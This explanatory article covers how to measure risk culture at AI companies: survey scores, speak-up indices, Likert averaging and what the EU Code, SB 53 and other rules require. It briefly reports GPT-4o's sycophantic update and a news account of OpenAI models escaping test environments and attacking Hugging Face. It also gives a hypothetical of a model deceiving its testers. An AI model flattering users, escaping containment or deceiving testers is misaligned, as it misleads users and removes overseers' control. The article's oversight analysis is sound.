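# Measuring AI risk culture: risk-awareness scores, speak-up confidence and other indicators

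## Risk culture and what an indicator of it is

Risk culture is an organisation's shared norms, attitudes and behaviour concerning noticing, discussing and controlling risk. Banks, hospitals, airlines and nuclear operators have tried for years to measure it, mostly by surveying their staff, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now face demands for similar evidence. Two numbers get most of the attention. A risk-awareness score is the average answer to survey questions on how well staff know the risks and their own duties. A speak-up index combines several questions on whether staff expect that they can raise a concern without punishment and that someone will deal with it. AI companies have published little such data, so most knowledge of these measures comes from the older industries.

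Senior managers make the large decisions about risk, but Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that people several levels below them create, influence and observe it. An engineer watches a model misbehave in a test, while the executive who decides on the release reads a summary. The managers between them have reasons to pass on good news, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of the information they need. Management therefore wants to know in advance whether staff would notice a risk (risk awareness) and whether they would report it (speak-up confidence).

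In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good and a small trial with users went well, but some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the positive results, began withdrawing it within days and later called the launch "the wrong call". The testers had not named flattery as the fault, and some worried more about tone and style. Early warnings from staff can be this vague, which makes them easy to overrule or leave unsaid.

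### The parts of risk culture

Campos and colleagues define risk culture as the norms, attitudes and behaviour related to the "awareness, management and controls of risks". They take the wording from *Strong risk culture* (2023) by the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises banks in the euro area, and adapt it to AI only by removing "in a bank" from the end of the sentence. Because the definition covers behaviour as well as attitudes, a survey of opinions can measure only part of risk culture.

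Under the general heading of culture, Campos and colleagues distinguish three things:

- Tone from the top is what senior leaders communicate about risk and safety. They regard it as the ultimate driver of the other two.
- Risk culture in the narrow sense is the everyday norms and habits of everyone else, which shape small decisions that no executive ever sees.
- Speak-up culture is a workplace where employees feel able to raise concerns without fear of the consequences. It includes ways to report anonymously. Campos and colleagues think it important at AI developers because staff there may stumble on new risks by accident.

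Other bodies divide risk culture into different elements. The ECB's article concentrates on tone from the top, pay incentives, and clear ownership of risks. The VMIA's *Risk Culture Guide* (2025), from the public insurer of the Australian state of Victoria, has eight principles, including the "escalation of bad news". The choice of elements affects how a company is assessed. For example, a company that paid bonuses only for shipping on time would look weak on the ECB's list but might look healthy in a survey about speaking up. The ECB (2026) plans to replace its draft guide on governance and risk culture with a report on good practices in early 2027.

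The parts are worth keeping separate because one can fail while the others hold. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes two employees who emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. Months after the emails, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, includes a spokesman's reply that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

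If the newspaper's account is right, these two employees noticed the risk and spoke up about it, and a survey could have scored them highly on both. The failure was in how the executives responded to the warning. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, where a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed. The paper argues that permission to raise a concern does not by itself change the outcome, which depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive. This is why speak-up confidence includes both the expectation that speaking up is safe and the expectation that it will get a response, since an index based only on fear of punishment would have missed the failure in both cases.

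Fear also matters. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, have written to its oversight bodies that people in their line of work "see risks before anyone else". Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that staff could disagree openly until the dismissals, and that the way the company handled and explained them has made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a dispute. It raises an awkward question for anyone running a survey, because it describes a change that took about a week, and culture is supposed to change slowly.

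### Culture and safety climate

Researchers distinguish safety culture from safety climate, which can change faster. Safety culture, which is closely related to risk culture, is the ingrained practices, beliefs and values of an organisation, including some that staff would not think to put into words. Safety climate is what staff say at a given moment about how their organisation treats safety. *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, a study of the Indonesian construction industry, traces the term "safety climate" to the researcher Zohar, who used it to mean a summary of the perceptions that employees share about their work environment. Dismissals can change those perceptions within days, while the underlying habits may take years to change or may not change at all.

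A survey measures climate. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) defines climate as the combined attitudes of everyone in a clinical area, and calls one person's attitude an opinion. The paper reports answers from 10,843 health workers in 203 clinical areas in the United States, Britain and New Zealand, and describes the result as a "snapshot". A questionnaire mostly cannot measure values, competence or actual behaviour.

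Many practitioners use the terms interchangeably. In *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*, Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023) trace "safety culture" to an international nuclear safety group that coined the term after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They report more than 51 definitions since then and at least 220 surveys across industries. They criticize questionnaires for picking up surface beliefs but missing the shared assumptions beneath them. Researchers tend to study those assumptions through interviews and focus groups, as *From concept to practice*, a review of patient safety in dentistry, also notes.

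Surveys and interviews can give different pictures of the same profession. In October 2022 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and two partner bodies surveyed 1,823 risk and finance professionals about the risk culture of their organisations, and also held interviews and discussion groups. ACCA's *Risk Culture* (2023) describes the survey answers as overconfident compared with what people said in conversation. People voiced frustrations there that had not shown up in the ratings, so a company with only the ratings would have missed them. The interviews are not necessarily more accurate, though, because people who volunteer to talk about risk culture may well be the ones with a grievance.

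Given this distinction, if a company's average rises sharply within three months, it is more likely that perceptions changed, or that people answered differently, than that the culture changed. Kroll and colleagues warn against engineers' habit of treating culture as an operating system they can install, and a quarterly score encourages that habit. Survey questions may also be of little use outside the industry they were written for. Sexton and colleagues adapted their survey from one for airline crews, which researchers had written after finding that most airline accidents involved breakdowns in teamwork, leadership and speaking up. Only about a quarter of the aviation questions proved useful in hospitals. A company that copies a hospital survey into an AI laboratory should expect a similar share of the questions to be of little use until someone has tested them there.

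### Indicators and the Likert item

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number that an organisation tracks regularly to judge whether it is meeting an aim. A survey result becomes a KPI when the organisation sets a target for it, such as raising the speak-up index to 4.0 by December. Banks often tie bonuses to KPIs, and the ECB has found that these KPIs are based too heavily on financial results, even for chief risk officers.

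Campos and colleagues define a key risk indicator as a measurable signal that stands in for a risk. They pair it with a key control indicator, which stands in for how well the safeguards work. Each has a threshold, and if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. In their fictional example, once a model scores 60% on a test of hacking skill, the developer must have a certain level of cyber security in place. If it cannot reach that level, development stops.

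The same survey score can serve as a KPI, which measures progress towards a target, or as a risk indicator, which triggers an alert, for instance when any department's speak-up index falls below 3.0. Campos and colleagues do not set a threshold for culture. Their control indicators cover containment of the model, its deployment, and proof that it is safe, while culture is described in words under governance. A culture score therefore triggers no action unless the company specifies one.

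Indicators also differ in timing. A lagging indicator counts what has already gone wrong, such as accidents, fines or losses. A leading indicator is supposed to change before harm occurs, and this early warning is the main appeal of measuring culture. The ECB argues that weaknesses in risk culture may signal future losses or misconduct, while healthy finances can hide those weaknesses. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, is an example. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. The bank's handling of the test result might have revealed the problem at a time when its profits would not have.

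Leading indicators are appealing when the harm is a catastrophe that has not happened yet. They are also hard to check in that case, because there is no record of catastrophes to compare the scores with. A score is a leading indicator only if low values tend to come before harm, which has to be tested.

Nearly all these scores start from the Likert item, a statement that people answer on an ordered scale. A sample for an AI company might read:

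*If I saw a model behave unsafely during a test, I would know whom to tell.*

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 1 |
| Disagree | 2 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 3 |
| Agree | 4 |
| Strongly agree | 5 |

Agreement with some statements is a bad sign. For example, Sexton and colleagues included one saying that it is difficult to discuss mistakes in the respondent's unit. They reversed the scores for such items before combining them with the rest, so that a 5 became a 1 and a 4 became a 2.

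Small differences in wording change what an item measures. The sample above asks about the respondent's own knowledge. VMIA's guide has ten statements, each rated from 1 to 5, with a separate box for "don't know". Its statement on bad news is about whether *most people* in the organisation would be comfortable telling a manager about a badly managed risk. Respondents can answer it without admitting their own fear, but they have to guess about their colleagues.

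### The quiet team

If a team of engineers has filed no safety concerns for a year, it may have had no problems, its members may be afraid to speak up, or they may not have recognised the problems they had. An outside observer could not tell these cases apart.

A little arithmetic shows why. The number of concerns that a team can be expected to file is roughly

problems that exist × share that staff notice × share of those that they report.

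A team with 2 problems that notices and reports both will file 2 concerns. A team with 20 problems that notices half of them and reports a fifth of those will also file 2 (20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2). A team will file none if it has no problems, notices none or reports none of those it notices. The count alone therefore can't be used to work out how many problems a team has, what share it notices or what share of those it reports, and a manager who rewards low counts may be rewarding teams for not reporting problems.

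Surveys of risk culture are meant to measure the second and third factors separately. The risk-awareness score bears on whether staff notice problems, and the speak-up index on whether they report them. Neither score is a probability, so an average of 4.2 out of 5 does not mean that staff would report 84% of what they see. The scores can still help distinguish between teams with the same low count. A team that files few reports but knows the risks well and feels safe to speak probably has little to report. If a team with equally few reports has a low speak-up index, somebody should talk to the team. VMIA lists fear of reprisal among its red flags, and it suggests interviews by peers or outsiders as a check on survey answers, because people may worry about how their leaders will react to what they say.

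The answers also have to be broken down by team. In the hospital survey by Sexton and colleagues, one in five respondents said it was difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care. In some clinical areas nobody reported this difficulty and in others half the staff did, so the average described few areas well.

An invented AI company sends all 400 of its staff a survey on risk awareness and speaking up, and 240 answer. The response rate, the share of invited staff who answer, is 240 ÷ 400, or 60%. According to Ellis and colleagues, many researchers want a rate above 60% before they trust such a survey, so the company is exactly at the threshold. As with the quiet team, the silence of the other 160 people could have several causes. Some will have been busy or tired of surveys, and some may not have believed that their answers would stay anonymous.

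## What AI rules and standards ask companies to measure

No AI law or standard appears to require a company to reach a particular score on a staff survey. The closest is a line in a voluntary European code that gives a good survey result as an example of what a healthy risk culture looks like. Other rules cover reporting channels, staff awareness or the board's duties, and a company can comply with them without a survey.

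Independent experts wrote the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is for the small number of companies with the most advanced models. In Measure 8.3, these companies commit to promoting a healthy risk culture and to making sure that the people responsible for systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them.

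### What counts as a systemic risk

In banking, a systemic risk is usually the danger that one failure sets off others. The AI Act gives the term a different meaning. It is a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that other companies build on those models. The impact may come from the sheer reach of a model or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code names four systemic risks that every company following the chapter must examine:

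- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more severe
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers

Companies must also look for others, and the Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power.

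The definition affects how a company should word its survey. An engineer may be comfortable reporting a broken fire door but very wary of reporting, a week before launch, that the company's flagship model deceives its testers. If the survey question mentions only "safety concerns", the engineer could answer with the fire door in mind. To provide evidence about Measure 8.3, a question has to name the kind of risk and probably give an example, since few employees will know the legal definition.

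### The seven indicators

Measure 8.3 lists seven examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture. In plainer words, they are:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining to staff the company's safety framework, its written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.
2. People can discuss decisions about systemic risk openly and challenge them.
3. Staff who assess and reduce these risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
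4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so, and understand the safety framework.
5. Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who bring the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad appraisals and a hostile work environment.

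A regulator could check some of these seven indicators from documents alone, such as whether the yearly notice about whistleblower protection went out. Only the survey indicator depends directly on what staff say about themselves, so it is the closest of the seven to the scores that companies put on dashboards.

A company can do well on one indicator and badly on another. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees emailed warnings that led to no extra security. If that is right, the problem would have shown up under the indicator about acting on reports, which does not mention a survey.

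The survey indicator "comfortable raising concerns" is a good measure of whether employees expect to be safe when they speak up, but only a loose measure of whether they expect a response, because a person can be comfortable sending emails that nobody acts on. A company that wants its survey to cover both parts of speak-up confidence will have to add a question that the Code does not suggest.

### Comfort, channels and understanding

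The survey indicator combines three separate things. Comfort is a feeling or an expectation, and only the employee can report it. Knowing the channels and understanding the framework are matters of knowledge, so a survey can either ask people to rate themselves or test them. The sample questions below are invented:

| Part of the indicator | Self-rating | Test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable raising concerns | "I would be comfortable reporting a severe risk from one of our models." | Not possible |
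| Aware of the channels | "I know how to report such a risk." | "Name one way to report it anonymously." |
| Understands the framework | "I understand our safety framework." | "Which of these test results would stop a release?" |

Self-ratings and tests can give very different results. Someone who confidently misremembers the framework may rate themselves a 5 and then fail the test. The Code concerns what staff know, so tests are closer to its wording than self-ratings, although self-ratings are easier to write and average.

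The parts on channels and on the framework belong in a risk-awareness score, and the part on comfort belongs in a speak-up index. Merging all three into one number can hide the result that matters most. If staff average 4.6 out of 5 on knowing the channels, 4.5 on understanding the framework and 2.6 on comfort, the combined average of 3.9 looks respectable, even though staff know where to report a problem but are uncomfortable doing so.

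### What Measure 8.3 leaves open

The Code specifies that the survey be anonymous, but not who should run it, how often, how the questions should be worded, what answer scale to use, what minimum response rate is needed or what result would count as good. It also leaves unclear who counts as "staff". The commitment itself concerns people with assigned responsibilities for systemic risk, while the survey indicator could refer to all employees.

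Measure 8.3 leaves companies room to choose how they describe their survey results. Suppose that at the invented company, where 240 of the 400 staff answered the survey, 168 people agree that they would be comfortable reporting a severe risk. That is 70% of those who answered, but only 42% of the staff. Suppose also that all 12 members of the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities answered, and 9 of them disagreed. The company could report that its survey "found staff comfortable raising concerns", and this would not clearly conflict with Measure 8.3. A critic could point to the testing team, whose answers arguably matter most, and conclude the opposite.

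The Code does set numbers elsewhere in the chapter. A company has two days to send an initial report if its model causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code describes 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most model evaluations. It also requires independent outside evaluators to test the models, with some exceptions, but a company's own HR department may run the culture survey.

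Leaving out the pass mark is defensible. AI companies have published so little survey data that any threshold would have been a guess, and a fixed number would give managers a reason to push the answers towards it. These reasons don't apply to the other omissions, because requiring a company to state its response rate, its exact questions and the date of the survey doesn't depend on industry data.

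Companies can also leave their culture surveys out of what they publish. Under Measure 10.2, they publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on particular models where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The model summaries cover the results of risk assessments and the technical safeguards. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, may still be able to see the surveys. Measure 10.1 commits companies to keep records of the processes, measures and key decisions in how they handle systemic risk, and to provide them on request. The Code's glossary includes the commitment on risk culture among the governance measures that reduce systemic risk, so a survey run under Measure 8.3 would probably fall within those records.

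The survey indicator gives companies a reason not to survey their staff, because it is met only if the survey finds staff comfortable and informed. A company that skips the survey has passed over just one of seven examples, while one that gets a poor result has created evidence against itself, which the AI Office might request. A cautious lawyer could well advise against the survey. But a company without one has to show its healthy culture in some other way, and a poor result followed by visible fixes would be decent evidence that the company is promoting a healthy culture.

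### How binding the survey indicator is

The AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not itself require the survey. Providers may show that they meet this obligation by following the Code or by other adequate means. Those that follow the Code commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The Code gives the survey as one example of an indicator of that culture, in a list joined by "and/or".

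Measure 8.1 of the Code, on responsibilities, lists arrangements such as assigning the oversight of systemic risk to a board committee. A company that adopts all of them, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, has no such presumption, so a company could meet all seven indicators and still have to argue that its culture is healthy. It could also miss the survey indicator without automatically breaking its commitment.

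Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, adds that the AI Office can demand documents and order companies to correct problems. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, so employees who distrust internal channels can report to it instead.

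The fines are for breaches of the AI Act, and a low survey score is not in itself a breach. The AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, does not seem to have changed this part of the timetable. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the package postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

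Even with these powers, the authorities can be slow to learn what happens inside a company. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Regulators who learn of an attack that way are unlikely to hear about poor culture survey results unless they ask for them.

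The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. An earlier version of the list had 28 names, though the best-known developers were the same. Many signatories are small companies whose models are not advanced enough for the Safety and Security chapter to apply, so the survey indicator covers well under 21 companies. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, according to news reports.

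### California requires a channel

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, is binding, unlike the voluntary Measure 8.3, but it doesn't require a survey. Under the law, large frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenues above $500 million, must give certain employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee must believe in good faith either that the company has broken the law on frontier AI, or that a catastrophic risk arising from its activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

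The company must send whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive that report. Since the person reporting may be anonymous, the channel has to carry messages in both directions without revealing that person's identity.

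These duties address the half of speak-up confidence that Measure 8.3's survey mostly misses. A monthly update gives an employee some reason to expect a response, and the quarterly report makes it harder for a middle manager to hide bad news. The law also produces events that can be counted, such as reports received and updates sent on time. But a company can comply with the law even if nobody uses its reporting channel. The Code is more demanding, at least on paper, because its indicator is a channel that staff actively use.

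The law also sets a high threshold, since a report must describe a specific and substantial danger. The testers who thought that a new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off could hardly have met it. A company that designed its reporting channel only for reports that meet this threshold would miss warnings like theirs.

Another limit is that the law's protections for reporting catastrophic risks cover only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors from the protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under Californian law, so a colleague in London with the same job may have no equivalent right. A company that surveys only its protected employees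 would leave out people who can see problems and have more to fear from reporting them.

The law also requires companies to inform staff of their rights. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists workplace notices, information for new and remote employees, and a yearly written notice that employees have to acknowledge. A company could therefore report that 100% of these employees had acknowledged the notice. That figure wouldn't show whether they could say a month later how to use the channel, but a survey could.

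### ISO, NIST and Singapore

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, comes closest to requiring awareness. Companies adopt it voluntarily but must satisfy an auditor to be certified. Clause 7.3 requires people working under the organisation's control to be aware of its AI policy, how they help make the management system effective, and the consequences of not conforming to that system. An annex adds a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system, and a company must justify leaving this out.

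The clause sets no score and lets the company decide what to measure and how, so the company could offer the auditor training records, a quiz, interviews or a survey. The clause also covers less than the survey indicator in Measure 8.3, since an employee can know the AI policy well and still be afraid to report that a manager is ignoring it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations of every kind. GOVERN 4 covers a culture that considers and communicates AI risk. Its first item calls for policies and practices that foster critical thinking and put safety first. The second calls for teams to document the risks and possible impacts of the technology they work on and to communicate about those impacts. The third calls for practices that make it possible to test AI, identify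 incidents and share information. Training comes under GOVERN 2. All of these provisions describe what an organisation should have in place, so a company could meet the first item of GOVERN 4 with a written policy that no employee had read.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued final rules on 7 October 2026 for banks, insurers and other financial firms that use AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* states that the 2027 date applies to oversight and risk management systems, where a duty concerning culture would belong.

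MAS's announcement of the November 2025 draft, carried by Mondo Visione, gave boards and senior managers a key role in "fostering the appropriate risk culture for the use of AI". It gave no measure of whether they had succeeded. Summaries of the final version have a different emphasis. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) mentions stronger oversight with clear accountabilities, but not culture.

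The provisions fall into four groups:

| What the company has to show | Where it appears | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| A survey result | Measure 8.3, survey indicator | Voluntary, and only an example |
| A reporting channel | SB 53 | Law for large frontier developers |
| | ISO/IEC 42001, annex | Needed for a certificate unless the company justifies leaving it out |
| Awareness, information or training | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 7.3 | Needed for a certificate |
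| | SB 53, notice of rights | Law |
| | NIST, GOVERN 2 | Voluntary |
| A commitment to a healthy culture | Measure 8.3, main text | Binding only on companies that rely on the Code |
| | NIST, GOVERN 4 | Voluntary |
| | Singapore, November 2025 draft | Supervisory expectation |

None of these documents sets a minimum risk-awareness score on a 1 to 5 scale or a threshold for a speak-up index. VMIA's questionnaire uses a 1 to 5 scale, but it is an insurer's general guide to risk culture, not an AI standard. An AI company that announces it has reached its target of 4.0 is citing a target that the company or its consultants chose and that no regulator has endorsed.

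A common standard could still develop without new legislation. Many of the Code's commitments require "appropriate" measures, and under its glossary companies can meet that requirement by following best practice, defined as whatever providers of the most advanced models accept as best at the time. If several of these providers used the same survey questions and published their results, a company with a vaguer survey would find it harder to call its own approach appropriate.

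## Risk-awareness scores

There is no official threshold to meet, so a company can decide what its risk-awareness score measures. The survey items may cover which risks exist, what the employee's own duties are, how serious a risk is, or whether the company has the right view of it. A person can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the score means little unless the company also publishes the items.

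### Four meanings of awareness

These invented items for an AI company measure one meaning each:

| What the item measures | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Knowing which risks exist | "I can name the most serious harms that the model I work on could cause." |
| Knowing one's own duties | "If a test result crossed a limit in our safety framework, I would know what I have to do." |
| Rating a risk as serious | "Losing control of an advanced AI model is a serious risk." |
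| Agreeing with the company's view | "Our safety framework concentrates on the right risks." |

A risk-awareness score can combine knowledge of risks, knowledge of duties, ratings of how serious the risks are, and agreement with the company's framework. Only the knowledge items have right and wrong answers, and only they are relevant to Measure 8.3 of the EU's Code. Experts disagree about how serious the risks are, so a low rating can come from ignorance or from long thought. Agreement with the framework is an opinion about management's work, so including it in the average means the score partly measures loyalty.

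Even a careful questionnaire can combine two questions in one item. One of VMIA's ten statements is that staff have good tools for managing risk and good training in how to use them. Someone who has good tools but no training cannot answer it accurately.

### The mean and percent favourable

Suppose that the 240 people who answered the survey at the invented company rate the item on duties. The mean is

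(5 × n₅ + 4 × n₄ + 3 × n₃ + 2 × n₂ + 1 × n₁) ÷ n

where n₅ is the number of people who chose 5, and so on, and n is the number who answered. The table shows the company's answers next to those of a second workforce of the same size, which is split.

| Answer | Score | Invented company | Split workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 5 | 48 | 120 |
| Agree | 4 | 120 | 32 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 3 | 48 | 26 |
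| Disagree | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| **Mean** | | **3.77** | **3.77** |
| **Favourable (4 or 5)** | | **70%** | **63%** |
| **Unfavourable (1 or 2)** | | **10%** | **26%** |

For the invented company, the scores add up to 240 + 480 + 144 + 32 + 8 = 904, so the mean is 904 ÷ 240 = 3.77. The split workforce has the same total and the same mean, but 62 of its people say they would not know what to do, compared with 24 at the invented company. A manager who saw only the mean would have no reason to look for the split, which could be between departments, for example if the researchers wrote the framework and the product engineers were never trained in it.

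On a scale of 1 to 5, a mean of 3.77 is 69% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest ((3.77 − 1) ÷ 4). Dividing 3.77 by 5 gives 75%, which is misleading because the scale starts at 1. By that method, a workforce in which everybody strongly disagreed would score 20%.

Percent favourable also misses some changes in the answers. If all 24 people who disagreed at the invented company moved to the middle answer, the mean would rise to 3.90 but percent favourable would stay at 70%. The two measures can also rank the same items differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements from 1 to 5. The statement that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation had a mean of 3.39, and 51% agreed with it. The statement that some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about had a lower mean,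 3.34, but more agreement, 57%. A company that wanted to show progress could pick whichever measure had improved. Publishing how many people gave each of the five answers would prevent this.

A company that offers a "don't know" box, as VMIA does, has to decide how to count it. Suppose that 40 of the 48 people who chose the middle option would have ticked that box instead. Leaving them out would raise the mean from 3.77 to 3.92 and percent favourable from 70% to 84%, but only because the company had stopped counting people who said they were unaware. On a knowledge item, "don't know" is an answer, so the percentage of people who chose it belongs next to the mean.

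### Reverse-worded items

Some people tick "agree" all the way down a page. To limit the effect on scores, survey writers word some items in the opposite direction, such as "Noticing dangerous behaviour in a model is somebody else's job." They reverse the scores for these items before averaging, as in the hospital survey. Someone who ticks 4 on all ten items of a survey, two of them reversed, then scores 3.6 instead of 4.0. This only partly corrects the score, but the contradictory answers also help identify people who did not read the questions.

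The method assumes that disagreeing with the reversed statement is the same as agreeing with its opposite, but Field's results call this into question. Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. Reversing the second statement changes its mean from 3.13 to 2.87, more than a full point below the first statement's 3.92, although both seem to measure concern about the same thing. Some of the overlap may come from a habit of agreeing with survey statements, but a person can also reasonably think most warnings are exaggerated and still want researchers to take the subject seriously. Averaging the two items would give a score of about 3.4, which wouldn't accurately describe either opinion.

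### The dispute over averaging

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to average such answers. The five answers have an order, but the distances between them may not be equal. Moving from "disagree" to "neither" may reflect a smaller change of opinion than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". Field averaged answers about familiarity in the same way, counting "never heard of it" as 0, "heard of it" as 1 and "know it well" as 4, which treats having heard of a term as a quarter of the way to knowing it well.

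The two workforces in the table show why the objection matters in practice. They tie at 3.77 only because the answers are scored from 1 to 5. If "strongly agree" counted as 6, the split workforce would lead by 4.27 to 3.97. If "strongly agree" stayed at 5 and "strongly disagree" counted as 0, the invented company would lead by 3.73 to 3.66. Both changes keep the answers in the same order, so the order alone cannot show which workforce is more aware.

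Defenders of the mean reply that it uses all five answers, whereas percent favourable reduces them to two groups. The unequal steps also tend to matter less over many items, because they are unlikely to distort every item in the same direction. The median (the middle answer when all are in order), which critics often recommend, performs worse here. It is 4 for the invented company and 4.5 for the split workforce, so the split workforce would rank higher despite its 62 uninformed people. A mean over a dozen items is a reasonable summary if the company shows the spread of answers beside it. If teams are compared to two decimal places on the mean of a single item, the result depends heavily on which numbers were assigned to the answers.

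### Self-rating against testing

All these calculations rely on people's own reports of what they know. *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* used both available methods to measure how well respondents understood AI. Respondents rated the statement "I have a solid understanding of artificial intelligence" and took a 31-question multiple-choice test, with four possible answers to each question, such as "What makes AI intelligent?"

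If people judged their own knowledge well, their self-rated and tested scores would rise together. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 1 when two scores rise together in an exact straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies of adults in which the correlations between self-rated and tested AI literacy were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05. Squaring the pooled correlation of 0.055 shows that about 0.3% of the differences in tested literacy go along with differences in self-rated literacy.

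The estimate is less reliable than the combined sample of 2,765 people suggests. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating scale. In the largest, which carries 77% of the weight, the reported correlation and significance value do not fit the sample size. Without that study, the estimate rises to 0.107, which is still very low. A poor test could also produce a correlation this low, since scores that are mostly noise would not correlate with anything. But Verí also reports that the test behind the 0.04 correlation had a correlation of 0.58 with another test of AI knowledge, so its scores were not just noise.

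Teachers show the same weak link between self-ratings and test scores. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan a self-rating questionnaire and a test covering the same areas. A typical self-rating item was "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". In a typical test question, they chose which classroom task suits a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming. Correlations between the parts of the two measures ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The researchers grouped the teachers by their patterns of answers and found 43 who rated themselves high but tested low, and 59 who rated themselves low but tested near the average.

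A separate analysis covered the 186 teachers who had already had some AI literacy education. The largest group of them, 75 people, mildly overestimated themselves, and no comparable group appeared among the teachers without that education. The study can't show that courses cause overconfidence, but when a company surveys its staff just after a training course, the course may have raised their confidence more than their knowledge.

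Tests also predicted people's performance better than self-ratings did. *GLAT (2024)* introduced a test of knowledge about generative AI and found that students' scores predicted how well they performed on tasks with a chatbot, while their ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT did not.

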